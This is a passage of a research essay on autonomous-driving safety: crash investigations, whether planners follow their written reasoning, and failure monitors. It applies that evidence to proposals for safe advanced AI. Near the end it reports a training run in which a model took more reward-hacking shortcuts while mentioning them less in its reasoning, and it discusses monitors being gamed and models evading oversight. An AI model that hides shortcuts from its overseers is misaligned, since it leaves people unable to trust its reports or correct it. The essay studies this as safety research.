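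### Whether a known cause led to a lasting repair

| Case | Public knowledge of the failing step | Repair | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Detailed | New prediction and braking rules | Unknown, testing nearly stopped |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Good in outline, details redacted | New response to collisions | Unknown, service ended |
| Waymo, towed pickup | Brief explanation by Waymo | New motion prediction | None known |
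| Waymo, school buses | Mostly behaviour only | Software updates and a recall | Yes |
| Waymo, closed lanes | Behaviour only | Freeway rides paused | Yes, before the pause |
| Tesla, poor visibility | Partial | Updated camera-degradation detector | Six later incidents under review |
| Tesla, traffic violations | Behaviour only | Fix at one intersection, 2023 recall | Similar reports after the recall |

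The three failures with a published internal cause have no known recurrence, while those for which only the behaviour was described tend to have one. This difference does not show that an identifiable cause leads to a lasting repair, because two of the three fleets stopped driving and the third failure can happen only with a very unusual truck.

How often a situation arises strongly affects this record. Suppose a repair removes nine in ten failures of a given kind. If a fleet used to pass 20 stopped school buses a week, it will still pass about two a week, and a bus camera will soon record it doing so. If the fleet used to hit an oddly towed truck twice a year, it will now do so about once every five years, with a 55 percent chance of going three years without a repeat. The repairs are equally effective, but only the truck repair looks successful.

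The school bus violations show that knowing what went wrong is not enough to fix it. Waymo's engineers could presumably see much more in their logs than outsiders can, yet violations continued after the first update. One reason may be that Waymo's system represents objects explicitly but learns how to respond to them. If a learned planner illegally passes a school bus that is correctly on its object list, engineers can't correct a line of code, as they could with PDM-Closed. They have to change the training and then check that the new behaviour holds from every angle and at every kind of junction.

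Structure therefore seems to help most with finding the component at fault, which is the first step of a repair. The Tempe crash is the clearest example, since the records show exactly where the prediction went wrong each time the object's class changed. Whether the repair also covers the next variation depends on how general it is and whether anyone tests for that.

### Which failures outsiders can examine

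Published investigations are a selected sample. Agencies choose crashes that are severe, widely reported or part of a pattern, so they publish no report when a car recovers from a strange scene. The sample therefore omits cases where explicit structure worked, such as a car avoiding someone in the road because a rule made it brake for any object in its lane.

The sample is also biased towards failures that are easy to explain. Investigators who find a clear internal cause write a detailed account that others cite, but otherwise they describe the behaviour or leave the case open. Anyone who reads only the detailed accounts will overestimate how often investigators can explain a crash. NTSB's account of the Tempe crash took 20 months. NTSB is still investigating a crash in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car hit a student, who reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened its own investigation of that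 crash in January 2026.

Investigators' ability to explain a crash can depend as much on their access to data as on the system's architecture. In a review of Tesla's older Autopilot system, NHTSA examined 446 crashes in depth, using video, logs and event data recorders (devices that store data from the last seconds before a crash). For another 510 crashes, it relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and had video and logs for only some of them. Both groups involved the same family of driver-assistance software, so the difference in what investigators could establish came largely from the records they had.

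Companies can also keep the public from reading what they send to regulators. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) requests confidentiality for the marked parts of the company's answers in the visibility case. Shepardson reported for Reuters that Tesla declared all of its answers to NHTSA's questions about its Texas robotaxis confidential, and that the agency said federal law restricts what it can release in such cases. Regulators also receive some information late. NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes, according to the agency's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

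Outsiders without internal data can only examine a car's behaviour. In September 2026, someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla robotaxis for speeding in school zones and supplied three links to video footage. NHTSA opened a review of the petition in October (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). Video can establish that a car drove too fast, but not whether it missed the sign, had the wrong hours for the school zone, or had learned from drivers who speed there.

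Stricter logging requirements would reduce some of these differences. NHTSA's request in the traffic-violation case, which covers time-stamped perception results, planned paths and warnings for every crash, is already close to a template. If every company had to record these data in a common format and hand them over within days, investigators could compare a Waymo crash with a Tesla crash more fairly.

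## Whether explicit intermediate outputs explain and predict failures

An intermediate output, such as Tesla's classification of a red light, may be correct, may affect the driving decision, and may warn of a failure early enough for the car or a person to act. These properties are easy to confuse, but an output can have one without the others. TransFuser++ correctly drew a box around a vehicle, but the box did not affect its decision, and it hit the vehicle. A decision can also depend on an output that gives no warning, because a confident wrong label looks the same in the logs as a confident right one.

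Recent experiments suggest that driving networks depend only partly on their intermediate outputs, and that their written explanations are often a poor guide to the planned path. Several signals predict failures better than chance, but they miss many failures or raise many false alarms.

### Altering an output to see whether the path changes

To test for dependence, researchers hold the sensor readings fixed, alter the intermediate output and compute the plan again. If *a*(*x*, *c*) is the path planned from sensor input *x* and intermediate output *c*, the effect of replacing *c* with *c*′ is

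*D*(*a*(*x*, *c*′), *a*(*x*, *c*)),

where *D* is the average distance between the two paths. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran this test when they deleted the cones from PlanT 2.0's object list.

Agreement between an intermediate output and the plan doesn't show that the planner used the output. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) points out that weather, road layout and traffic density influence both what a network perceives and what it plans. A red light can make the detector output "red" and make the planner brake even if the planner never uses the detector's output.

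A planner behind a bottleneck passes the test by construction, because the list contains everything it knows about the scene. The path is then *a*(*c*), so it can't respond to the scene unless the list changes. Engineers can therefore trace a bad path back to the first wrong entry, which *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes as an advantage of modular systems. But not every entry necessarily affects the path. For example, PlanT 2.0 did not steer around the warning sign without the cones.

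An auxiliary output is at the end of its own branch of the network, so the planner never receives it. Editing a predicted box therefore doesn't change the planned path. Researchers can instead edit the internal features that the planner uses.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests whether changing a planner's internal prediction about a nearby vehicle changes the car's own plan. The researchers trained probes, small models that read a prediction out of a network's internal features, and then shifted those features towards a different prediction, such as the vehicle slowing down. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a planner trained by behaviour cloning (direct imitation), 37 of 58 for one trained by trial and error, and 40 of 64 for one trained by another form of imitation. These planners therefore use their predictions of other traffic. In more than a third of cases,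 though, the plan stayed the same, so a wrong prediction in the log would not have explained a crash. Some of those vehicles may have been irrelevant to the plan, and shifting the features may also have changed more than the one prediction.

A single network can depend more on some inputs than on others. In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), researchers edited a driving model's text input. Changing the colour of a traffic light easily changed the car's behaviour, but changing only the route or only the target point had little effect.

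### Whether written reasoning determines the path

Many vision-language-action models write a short explanation before they plan. Nvidia's Alpamayo models, for example, write a sentence such as "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane" and then output a path for the next 6.4 seconds. The component that computes the path receives both the text and the image features, so the path doesn't necessarily depend on the text.

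Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes training that rewards agreement between the model's text and its path. A program converts the path into simple manoeuvres and compares them with the manoeuvre in the text. The reward is 1 if speed and steering both match, and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried several combinations of rewards on a small version of the model.

| Training | Reasoning grade (0 to 5) | Text–path consistency | Close encounters |
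|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Rewards for reasoning, consistency and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning improved the explanations but made them match the path less often. The consistency reward fixed this, but a model can score well by writing text that agrees with a path it would have chosen anyway. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reports that the training methods that produced the most accurate paths were among the most likely to produce justifications that didn't fit them. A method that rewarded faithful reasoning reduced the mismatch but lowered path accuracy by about 5 percent.

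*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's planned path depends on its text by replacing the text. ORION, a model trained on CARLA data, usually produced text that matched its speed changes. This agreement was misleading, because the path responded to the text but not to its meaning. When the researchers inserted text from a moment when ORION had braked, the planned distance over three seconds fell by 0.437 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, 0.429 metres, and repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

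Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of the text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made it travel 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. The researchers then placed a pedestrian near the curb and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The model hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it always stopped when it used its own text. The false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane.

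Nguyen and colleagues conclude that close coupling between the text and the driving makes the text a more faithful explanation but also lets errors in it cause crashes. They tested Alpamayo in CARLA, which looks unlike its training data, and expect weaker effects on familiar images. Under distribution shift, the text may therefore have the most influence in the scenes where it is most likely to be wrong. On one empty suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and got stuck in all four trials. When its text was an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time.

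Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran a similar test on recordings of real driving. They rewrote the decision in each model's text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", measured how much the path changed, and subtracted the change caused by a paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the camera images.

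| Model | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Images blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.20 m | 0.45 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION | −0.02 m | 0.18 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION depended more on the presence of text than on its content. Alpamayo 1.5 depended most on the content, but the effect was only about a fifth as large as that of blanking the cameras. When the researchers erased the object that a model's text had named as its reason, the new text no longer mentioned the object, but the new path did not always match the new text.

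Some models may depend little on the images either. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) replaced a driving model's images with a contradictory scene, and the model's planning scores barely changed.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each path ended on the side that the text named. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes, and Alpamayo 1.5's in 71 of 155, which is no better than chance. AutoVLA's paths, like ORION's, thus usually matched the text but depended little on it. The test probably understates how often Alpamayo's paths matched its text, because it didn't measure left and right relative to the lane. In one scene described in *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), the car moved left within its lane, as its text said, but ended up 6.6 metres to the right because the road curved.

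Yu and colleagues had people use video and the road layout to judge 150 outputs from Alpamayo 1.5, each pairing a written explanation with a driving path. The judges rejected 50 explanations, mostly for describing something the scene didn't support. Of the other 100, 74 matched the path, so about half of the outputs had a sound explanation that the path followed. The judges accepted 61 of 75 explanations about keeping the lane, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes. One person labelled most of the outputs. The researchers chose the outputs for variety, so these rates don't apply to everyday driving.

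### Disagreement between models as a warning

A warning signal doesn't have to explain anything. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several networks on different random samples of the same expert driving. Each network *k* gives a path *y* in scene *x* a score, log *q_k*(*y* | *x*), which is high if an expert would be likely to drive that path. The networks tend to agree in familiar scenes, where the recordings constrain them, and to diverge elsewhere. The warning signal is the variance of their scores:

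*u*(*y*) = Var_*k*[log *q_k*(*y* | *x*)].

Their method, robust imitative planning, also uses the scores to choose a path. The cautious version takes each path's lowest score and picks the path where that score is highest. Suppose three networks score driving on through the cones at −1, −2 and −12, and stopping at −4, −4 and −5. A planner using only the first network would drive on, but the cautious version compares −12 with −5 and stops. The variance of the scores is about 25 for driving on and 0.2 for stopping.

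The researchers trained on one CARLA town and tested on CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks with road shapes that the town lacked.

| Successful drives | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation learning | 66% | 60% | 20% |
| Privileged planner | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| One scoring network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Several networks, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Several networks, lowest score | 87% | 88% | 42% |

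Using several networks roughly doubled success at roundabouts, though most drives there still failed. The gain on unusual turns was within the margin of error. The privileged planner almost never succeeded, so here too a correct scene description didn't help a learned planner on unfamiliar roads.

To test the warning, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes per method that had ended in a crash and examined the signal four seconds before impact. The variance was a useful predictor, but a single network's confidence in its own path was not. In a variant called AdaRIP, an expert takes over when the variance crosses a threshold, and the model then learns from the expert's driving. Its success rate rose with the number of expert demonstrations, although the method is prone to forgetting what it learned earlier.

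High variance doesn't identify what is unfamiliar about a scene. Networks trained on the same recordings can also fail on the same scenes. If they all confidently predict that the car should keep going when there are hay bales ahead, the variance stays low and gives no warning.

Systems with different designs should share fewer blind spots. In *Integrating End-to-End and Modular Driving Approaches for Online Corner Case Detection*, Kaljavesi, Su and Diermeyer (2024) let a modular system drive a real vehicle while an end-to-end network planned in parallel. They flag a scene as a corner case, meaning a rare and difficult situation, when the two disagree. For example, a modular planner might ignore a hay bale missing from its object list while the network brakes for it.

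Kaljavesi and colleagues evaluated the method only qualitatively, so they didn't measure how many failures it catches or how often it raises a false alarm. Two sound plans can disagree, for example by passing an obstacle on different sides. If both plans fail in the same way, they don't disagree, and the method misses the failure. In Le Large and colleagues' test of Mosaic, FlowDrive's path also failed the safety check in about a quarter of the time steps in which PDM-Closed's did, so comparing those two planners could miss up to a quarter of those failures.

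### Written reasoning as a warning

Text can help predict a failure even if it doesn't cause the path. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, added noise, fog or brightness changes to the images of 1,996 scenes and compared Alpamayo-R1's output before and after. The path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the text changed and 4.1 metres when it didn't. These distances are larger than the shift at a typical point because the formula combines the deviations at all 64 points of the path. If the deviation is spread evenly, 21.8 metres is about 2.7 metres per point, and the researchers' 5-metre threshold for an unsafe change is about 0.6 metres per point.

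A change in the text became a less reliable warning as the distribution shift grew. With mild noise, it caught 79 percent of the unsafe changes and gave false alarms in 4 percent of the other cases. With the heaviest noise, it caught 63 percent and gave false alarms in 27 percent. Detecting a change also requires a clean copy of each image, which a car in real fog doesn't have. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest comparing the text from one moment to the next instead, but they have not tested this.

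Yu and colleagues built a monitor that needs no clean copy. A separate language model receives the driving model's text, the planned path and the path's position relative to the lane, and judges whether they match. People rated 27 percent of the mismatched paths as unsafe, compared with 3 percent of the matching ones. These figures cover the 100 pairs with reliable text, which included 9 unsafe paths. SelfOracle, an older detector, looks for unusual camera images instead.

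| Monitor | Unsafe paths caught | False alarms among 91 safe paths | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text–path check, Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | Not measured |
| Text–path check, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Text–path check, Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |
| SelfOracle, better version | 3 | 16 | Not measured |

The check caught more unsafe paths than SelfOracle, but the only fast version raised false alarms for two in five safe paths. It also can't detect a dangerous path that matches its text. People had already removed the unreliable texts, which no one can do while the car is driving.

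### When a warning makes the car safer

Explicit intermediate outputs improve safety only if they provide timely warnings with few false alarms, and those warnings trigger a safe response. In Tempe, Uber's software correctly predicted the collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 4 m/s² needs 12.5 metres to stop. A monitoring delay of 3.75 seconds adds 37.5 metres, while a delay of a tenth of a second adds one metre. *Dual Stress* (2026) tested timing directly by rerunning 85 simulated scenarios with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and concluded that the alarms were usable.

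False alarms matter because the response has a cost. If a share *p* of alarms is genuine, responding is worthwhile when

*p* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *C*,

where *L* is the harm that the response prevents after a genuine alarm and *C* is the cost of responding needlessly. The best monitor in Yu and colleagues' test raised 7 genuine alarms and 18 false ones, so *L* would have to be at least 2.6 times *C*. But 9 percent of those paths were unsafe. If only one path in 10,000 were unsafe, the same monitor would raise about 2,500 false alarms for each genuine one. Hard braking would then be a poor response, though saving the scene for later review might still be worthwhile. Requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of correct alarms about mismatches from 58 to 88 percent in one version of the monitor, but the share of mismatches it caught fell from 88 to 60 percent.

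Good detection scores don't guarantee that acting on a monitor's alarms will help. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for robots that handle objects. The monitors passed standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 verdicts, but none of 15 comparisons showed better results from acting on the alarms than from never intervening. Yu and colleagues tested only recorded pairs, so nobody knows yet whether acting on their alarms would make driving safer.

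The response can also cause harm. For example, stopping is usually safe on a quiet street but not in a fast freeway lane. In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026), a vision-language model lists facts about the scene, and a program removes or shortens candidate paths that conflict with them. The planner's choice therefore depends on the stated facts, and engineers can trace each intervention to one of them. A limit based on the free distance ahead helped mainly in scenes where the planner was already failing, and it made driving worse in others.

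*Commit2Drive* (2026) notes that guarantees for vision-language-action models still come mainly from rule-based checks outside the planner. The best evidence so far that such checks can prevent failures comes from Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, who roughly halved the share of routes with a pedestrian collision by adding rules to TFv6.

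## What the driving evidence implies for advanced AI

Several proposals for making advanced AI safe rely on an explicit model of the world, either inside the AI system or in a separate system that checks its actions. Engineers have tried versions of both in self-driving cars. Their experience supports explicit checks on a learned system's plans, but those checks benefit from features of driving that many other tasks lack.

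### Three proposals and what they make explicit

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. A world model predicts how an AI system's outputs would affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. The AI system can be a neural network that people can't interpret, because the guarantee comes from checking it against the world model.

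The world model can be more or less explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is near the bottom. Learned causal models that developers test against human-made ones rank higher, followed by causal models that experts have fully audited, and then models formally verified against the laws of physics.

One of their examples is a self-driving car. Its specification is a ranked set of driving rules. Its world model, partly hand-written and partly learned, covers other road users, the weather and the car's own parts. During the drive, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, and it has to satisfy only a smaller set of core safety rules.

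Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts events but doesn't pursue goals. One neural network generates theories, which consist of statements about the world and the causal links between them. Another network answers questions, such as how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. The weight of a theory *T* given the data *D* follows Bayes' rule,

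P(*T* | *D*) ∝ P(*T*) · P(*D* | *T*),

where P(*T*) shrinks exponentially with the length of the theory. The answer averages over all plausible theories. Suppose a theory with 80 percent of the weight predicts no harm from an action, and a theory with the other 20 percent predicts harm half the time. The average is a 10 percent risk, so a guardrail with a 1 percent limit would block the action, whereas a system that used only the best theory would allow it.

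People could read the theories, but learned networks generate them and estimate the probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect the more precise answers to often remain uninterpretable, like an expert's quick judgement. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version in which the variables are true-or-false statements in ordinary language. The training data distinguish direct observations from people's claims, so the system can learn that someone wrote a sentence without treating the sentence as true.

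Yann LeCun's architecture is explicit mainly in its division into modules with separate functions. LeCun (2023) describes a perception module that estimates the state of the world, a world model that predicts future states, a cost module that scores them, and an actor that searches for the best sequence of actions. The architecture also has a short-term memory and a "configurator" that sets up the other modules for each task. According to Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, training can pass error signals back through every module, so the architecture could be end-to-end in Chen and colleagues' sense.

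LeCun's (2024) *Objective-Driven AI* aims for systems that are "steerable and safe". But perception in this design produces an abstract learned representation, so the design has little explicit world structure if that means categories chosen by engineers. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that explicit planning would make the system much easier to interpret if researchers can understand the world model's hidden states. It also notes that LeCun does not specify the safety terms in the cost module.

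| Proposal | Explicit parts | Learned parts | Nearest driving design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | Specification, verification and, ideally, the world model | The AI system and often part of the world model | A learned planner with a separate safety check |
| Scientist AI | Readable theories or statements, limits on predicted harm | The networks that propose theories and estimate probabilities | A learned forecast that can veto a path |
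| LeCun's architecture | Division into modules, some cost terms | Perception and the world model | PDM-Closed's search, but over learned features |

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes another mixture, in which an agent learns a predictive model and builds a symbolic summary of it that a verifier can analyse. None of these designs is a modular pipeline like the one Uber ran in Tempe.

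### The inference from driving

An argument from the driving evidence to these proposals could run as follows:

1. In driving, explicit world structure reduces failures under distribution shift.
2. In other tasks, too, developers can describe in advance most of what matters for a safe decision.
3. When the description stops fitting the world, the system can detect this and switch to a safe action.
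4. People can check the results, so errors in the description come to light and developers can repair them.
5. Training doesn't teach the system to get around the structure.
6. Therefore, explicit structure will make advanced AI safer under distribution shift.

The driving experiments support only a narrower version of the opening premise. Adding hand-written rules shrank TFv6's generalization gap, but giving PlanT 2.0 perfect object positions did not shrink its gap. Explicitly computing or checking the response helped more reliably than explicitly describing the scene. This favours using a world model to test proposed actions, but gives little reason to expect a learned system to decide well just because its world model is readable.

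Bengio and colleagues made the stronger claim in 2025 that explicit causal structure would probably generalize better than a single large network. PlanT 2.0 doesn't refute this, because its list contained the positions of the cones but nothing about why a car should change lanes. A causal theory could include the blocked lane as the reason. But if cones and blocked lanes always occur together in the data, the theory that cones are the reason fits equally well. A system that keeps both theories would at least register uncertainty when the cones disappear, which PlanT 2.0 did not do.

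It is still unclear whether anyone can build such a system at scale. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that methods with an explicit world model have generally been less successful when the system has to learn that model. They add that researchers have so far tried the necessary inference methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

### Knowing what to describe

Driving has a fairly stable list of things that matter: road users, lanes, signals and free space. The list is never complete, as the hay bales and the closed freeway lanes showed, but engineers can partly cover the gaps with a general rule against hitting anything solid. Autoware's lidar-based emergency stop applies such a rule.

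Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. No sensor measures the harm in advice the way lidar measures distance. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could use a measurable substitute for harm, but a substitute that works in normal situations may stop working once a capable system optimizes for it.

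Scientist AI avoids a fixed list by using natural language, which can describe a hay bale or a legal duty as easily as a car. In the adaptation bound, this should lower λ, the part of the error that arises because a representation can't express the relevant difference. But the system still has to generate the relevant statement. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues compared the search for theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, where only visiting every point guarantees that no peak is missed.

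The safety proof that Bengio and colleagues published in 2026 doesn't close this gap. It addresses predictors that mislead people in a coordinated way. It doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, and it leaves open whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards. A predictor can therefore satisfy the theorem and still let a dangerous action through because it failed to foresee a new hazard.

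Human behaviour is difficult to model in any field. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the system should be safe under all of them. In Tempe, such a model would have included a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The drawback is excessive caution, because a car that must be safe whatever a pedestrian does might never drive past one.

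### A safe way to stop

A car can usually brake when it can't interpret a scene. Stopping on a freeway is dangerous, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can safely switch off a moving car's controller. Still, engineers can specify a backup manoeuvre and test it.

Many AI tasks have an even easier fallback than driving, because a guardrail that withholds an answer usually causes only a delay. A four-second check is acceptable for a report but too slow for a car. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. A predictor first forecasts the consequences, and the system allows the patch only if the forecast stays within set limits. But if attackers are already using the flaw that the patch would fix, blocking it does harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could also leave them unusable. For such tasks, someone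 also has to predict the consequences of doing nothing.

The fallback also depends on detecting the shift. Dalrymple and colleagues show how quickly a guarantee can weaken if the world model is sometimes wrong. Suppose a proof covers *n* steps and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step. The guarantee then holds with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

If a system has a one in 100,000 chance of making an error at each step, and errors are independent, it has a 99 percent chance of completing a 1,000-step task without an error, but only a 37 percent chance for a task of 100,000 steps. Distribution shift raises the error rate, possibly by an unknown amount. One proposed remedy is to limit how long a system can run before it must pass verification again.

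### Outcomes that people can check

Collisions are physical events that police, insurers and regulators can count, but comparing Waymo with human drivers still took tens of millions of miles. The harm from a misleading policy forecast may appear years later, and people may never trace it back to the forecast. When failures could be catastrophic, it is too dangerous to estimate their rate by waiting for them to happen.

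Even in driving, past results guarantee little once conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that a car that drives a million miles without an intervention probably fails less than once per million miles on similar roads. By the rule of three, that record excludes only rates above three per million miles with 95 percent confidence. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the estimate may no longer hold if people start to drive more aggressively around automated cars. They argue that developers of powerful AI should assume distribution shift will occur, because such systems will themselves create new situations.

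Some AI tasks are easier to check than driving, such as translating software from one programming language to another. The specification requires the new program to do what the old one did, without certain security flaws, and the world model has to cover only the possible inputs and attackers. A proof could then rule out failures that testers might never find. The driving record probably understates how well explicit world models would work for this kind of task, and overstates how well they would work for open-ended advice or planning.

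### Written reasoning as a partly explicit output

Most of today's language models have no engineer-designed world model. The closest thing to one is the chain of thought, the text a model writes before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends automated monitors that read this text and flag signs of intended misbehaviour.

Their argument rests on the design of the transformer, the network behind nearly all leading language models. For each word it produces, a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers. Results from later layers can get back to earlier ones only through the words the model writes. A long enough chain of reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, so hard tasks depend partly on what the model writes. For easier tasks, the model may tend to write down its reasoning even though it doesn't need to.

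Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may be incomplete. The model could write down the harmless part and compute the rest internally, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning at all. They also describe how the text could become less useful. Heavy training on outcomes might make it drift away from readable English, rewarding reasoning for looking good might make it a less accurate account of how the model reached its decision, and new architectures might not need to reason in words.

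Google has since reported a case in which training pressure made a model's written reasoning a less accurate account of its behaviour. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a training run that put direct pressure on that reasoning. The model's solutions came to show more signs of shortcuts, which earn a high score without doing the task as intended, while its reasoning mentioned them less. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the results don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

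| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Shortcut-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, the same 26 percent rise. It would then have mentioned 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by three fifths, when they had risen by about a quarter. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline in mentions.

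Alpamayo-R1 showed a similar effect in driving, where rewarding only good reasoning made the text match the path less often. Both results are evidence against the premise that training leaves the structure intact. An object list from a separately trained detector is less prone to this problem, because training the planner can't change the detector's output.

The 2026 version of Scientist AI applies the same kind of separation. Bengio and colleagues require that training never reward the predictor for the consequences of its answers. They bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by *C* · *R*. Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others, and *C* is the factor by which training can raise that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one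 in a million. They give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but nobody has measured them for a working system.

Researchers disagree about whether developers should train written reasoning to be easier to monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers scores for how readable and complete the text is, but advises against training on them because a model could learn to raise the scores without becoming easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that a suitable training objective improved monitoring, including for models whose reasoning had become less informative. It is still unclear whether the gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion. The same paper warns that recent models can do more without written reasoning, which would make the text closer to an auxiliary output than a step that some of their reasoning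 has to pass through.

### Hybrid driving systems as the closer parallel

Advanced AI systems increasingly resemble hybrid driving systems, which combine a large learned network with separate safeguards. Google treats model training, safeguards during use and monitoring after launch as distinct layers for Gemini 4 Argon. *AI Safety* likewise places Scientist AI within a wider system of independent verification and operational controls. The most relevant driving results therefore come from studies that added an explicit check to an existing planner.

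Those results are encouraging but modest. Explicit checks reduced collisions for Mosaic and TFv6, but Waymo's checking layer did not keep its cars from passing stopped school buses. A check helps only when its description of the situation is right and its rules cover the danger.

Layers can also fail together, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the question of whether AI safety methods in general do. If an agent proposes a harmful action once in 10,000 actions, and a guardrail independently misses one harmful action in 100, a harmful action gets through once in a million actions. But in Mosaic, one planner failed the safety check in about a quarter of the time steps in which the other failed it. If the guardrail likewise missed a quarter of the agent's harmful actions, one would get through every 40,000 actions, 25 times as often.

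In driving, lidar can make it less likely that a system and its backup fail in the same situations, because it provides evidence that the cameras lack. A guardrail model trained on much the same text as the agent it monitors has no such independent evidence. Developers could provide it for some tasks, for example by running proposed code in an isolated test environment instead of asking another model to judge it.

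### The best case for each view

**Structure makes AI safer.** Checking an action can be much easier than choosing a good one. The rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess well, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect that a readable world model may likewise be easier to build than a readable agent. The driving evidence fits this, because short hand-written rules and skills improved large networks, and ROSE-Drive's skills did so even before the developers had adapted them to the test. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the accurate model might exist only inside the AI's network, where nobody can verify it. The claim that structure makes AI safer is most convincing for tasks with a short specification and a safe way to refuse.

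One view is that explicit structure only makes failures easier to diagnose. Uber's records showed how each change in the pedestrian's classification disrupted the prediction of her path, but the car still killed her. PlanT 2.0's object list let researchers find the model's shortcuts but did not prevent them. On this view, structure mainly helps engineers improve the next version of a system, as when they extended PDM-Closed after seeing where it failed. This is useful for a fleet of cars, whose failures are mostly small and frequent enough to learn from, but much less useful if a system's first serious failure is irreversible. A readable record could still prevent harm if someone checks it before the system acts, and many AI tasks leave time for that. However, by the end of Google's training run, more than a third of the shortcuts were not mentioned in the record.

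**Structure does neither at scale.** This view applies Sutton's argument to safety, and the driving evidence supports it only in part. Pretraining replaced much of the benefit of scene labels, and TerraZero's learned planner overtook hand-written rules on interPlan. But TerraZero still received an explicit scene as input, and DrivoR still depended on maps and labelled objects during training. Larger training runs have replaced hand-written driving decisions more thoroughly than they have replaced explicit descriptions of the road. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* observes that designs with built-in guarantees mostly avoid neural networks or differ greatly from how leading models are usually trained, so they may fall behind in capability. If written reasoning also becomes optional, the most capable systems could end up with neither a usable world model nor a readable record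 of their reasoning.
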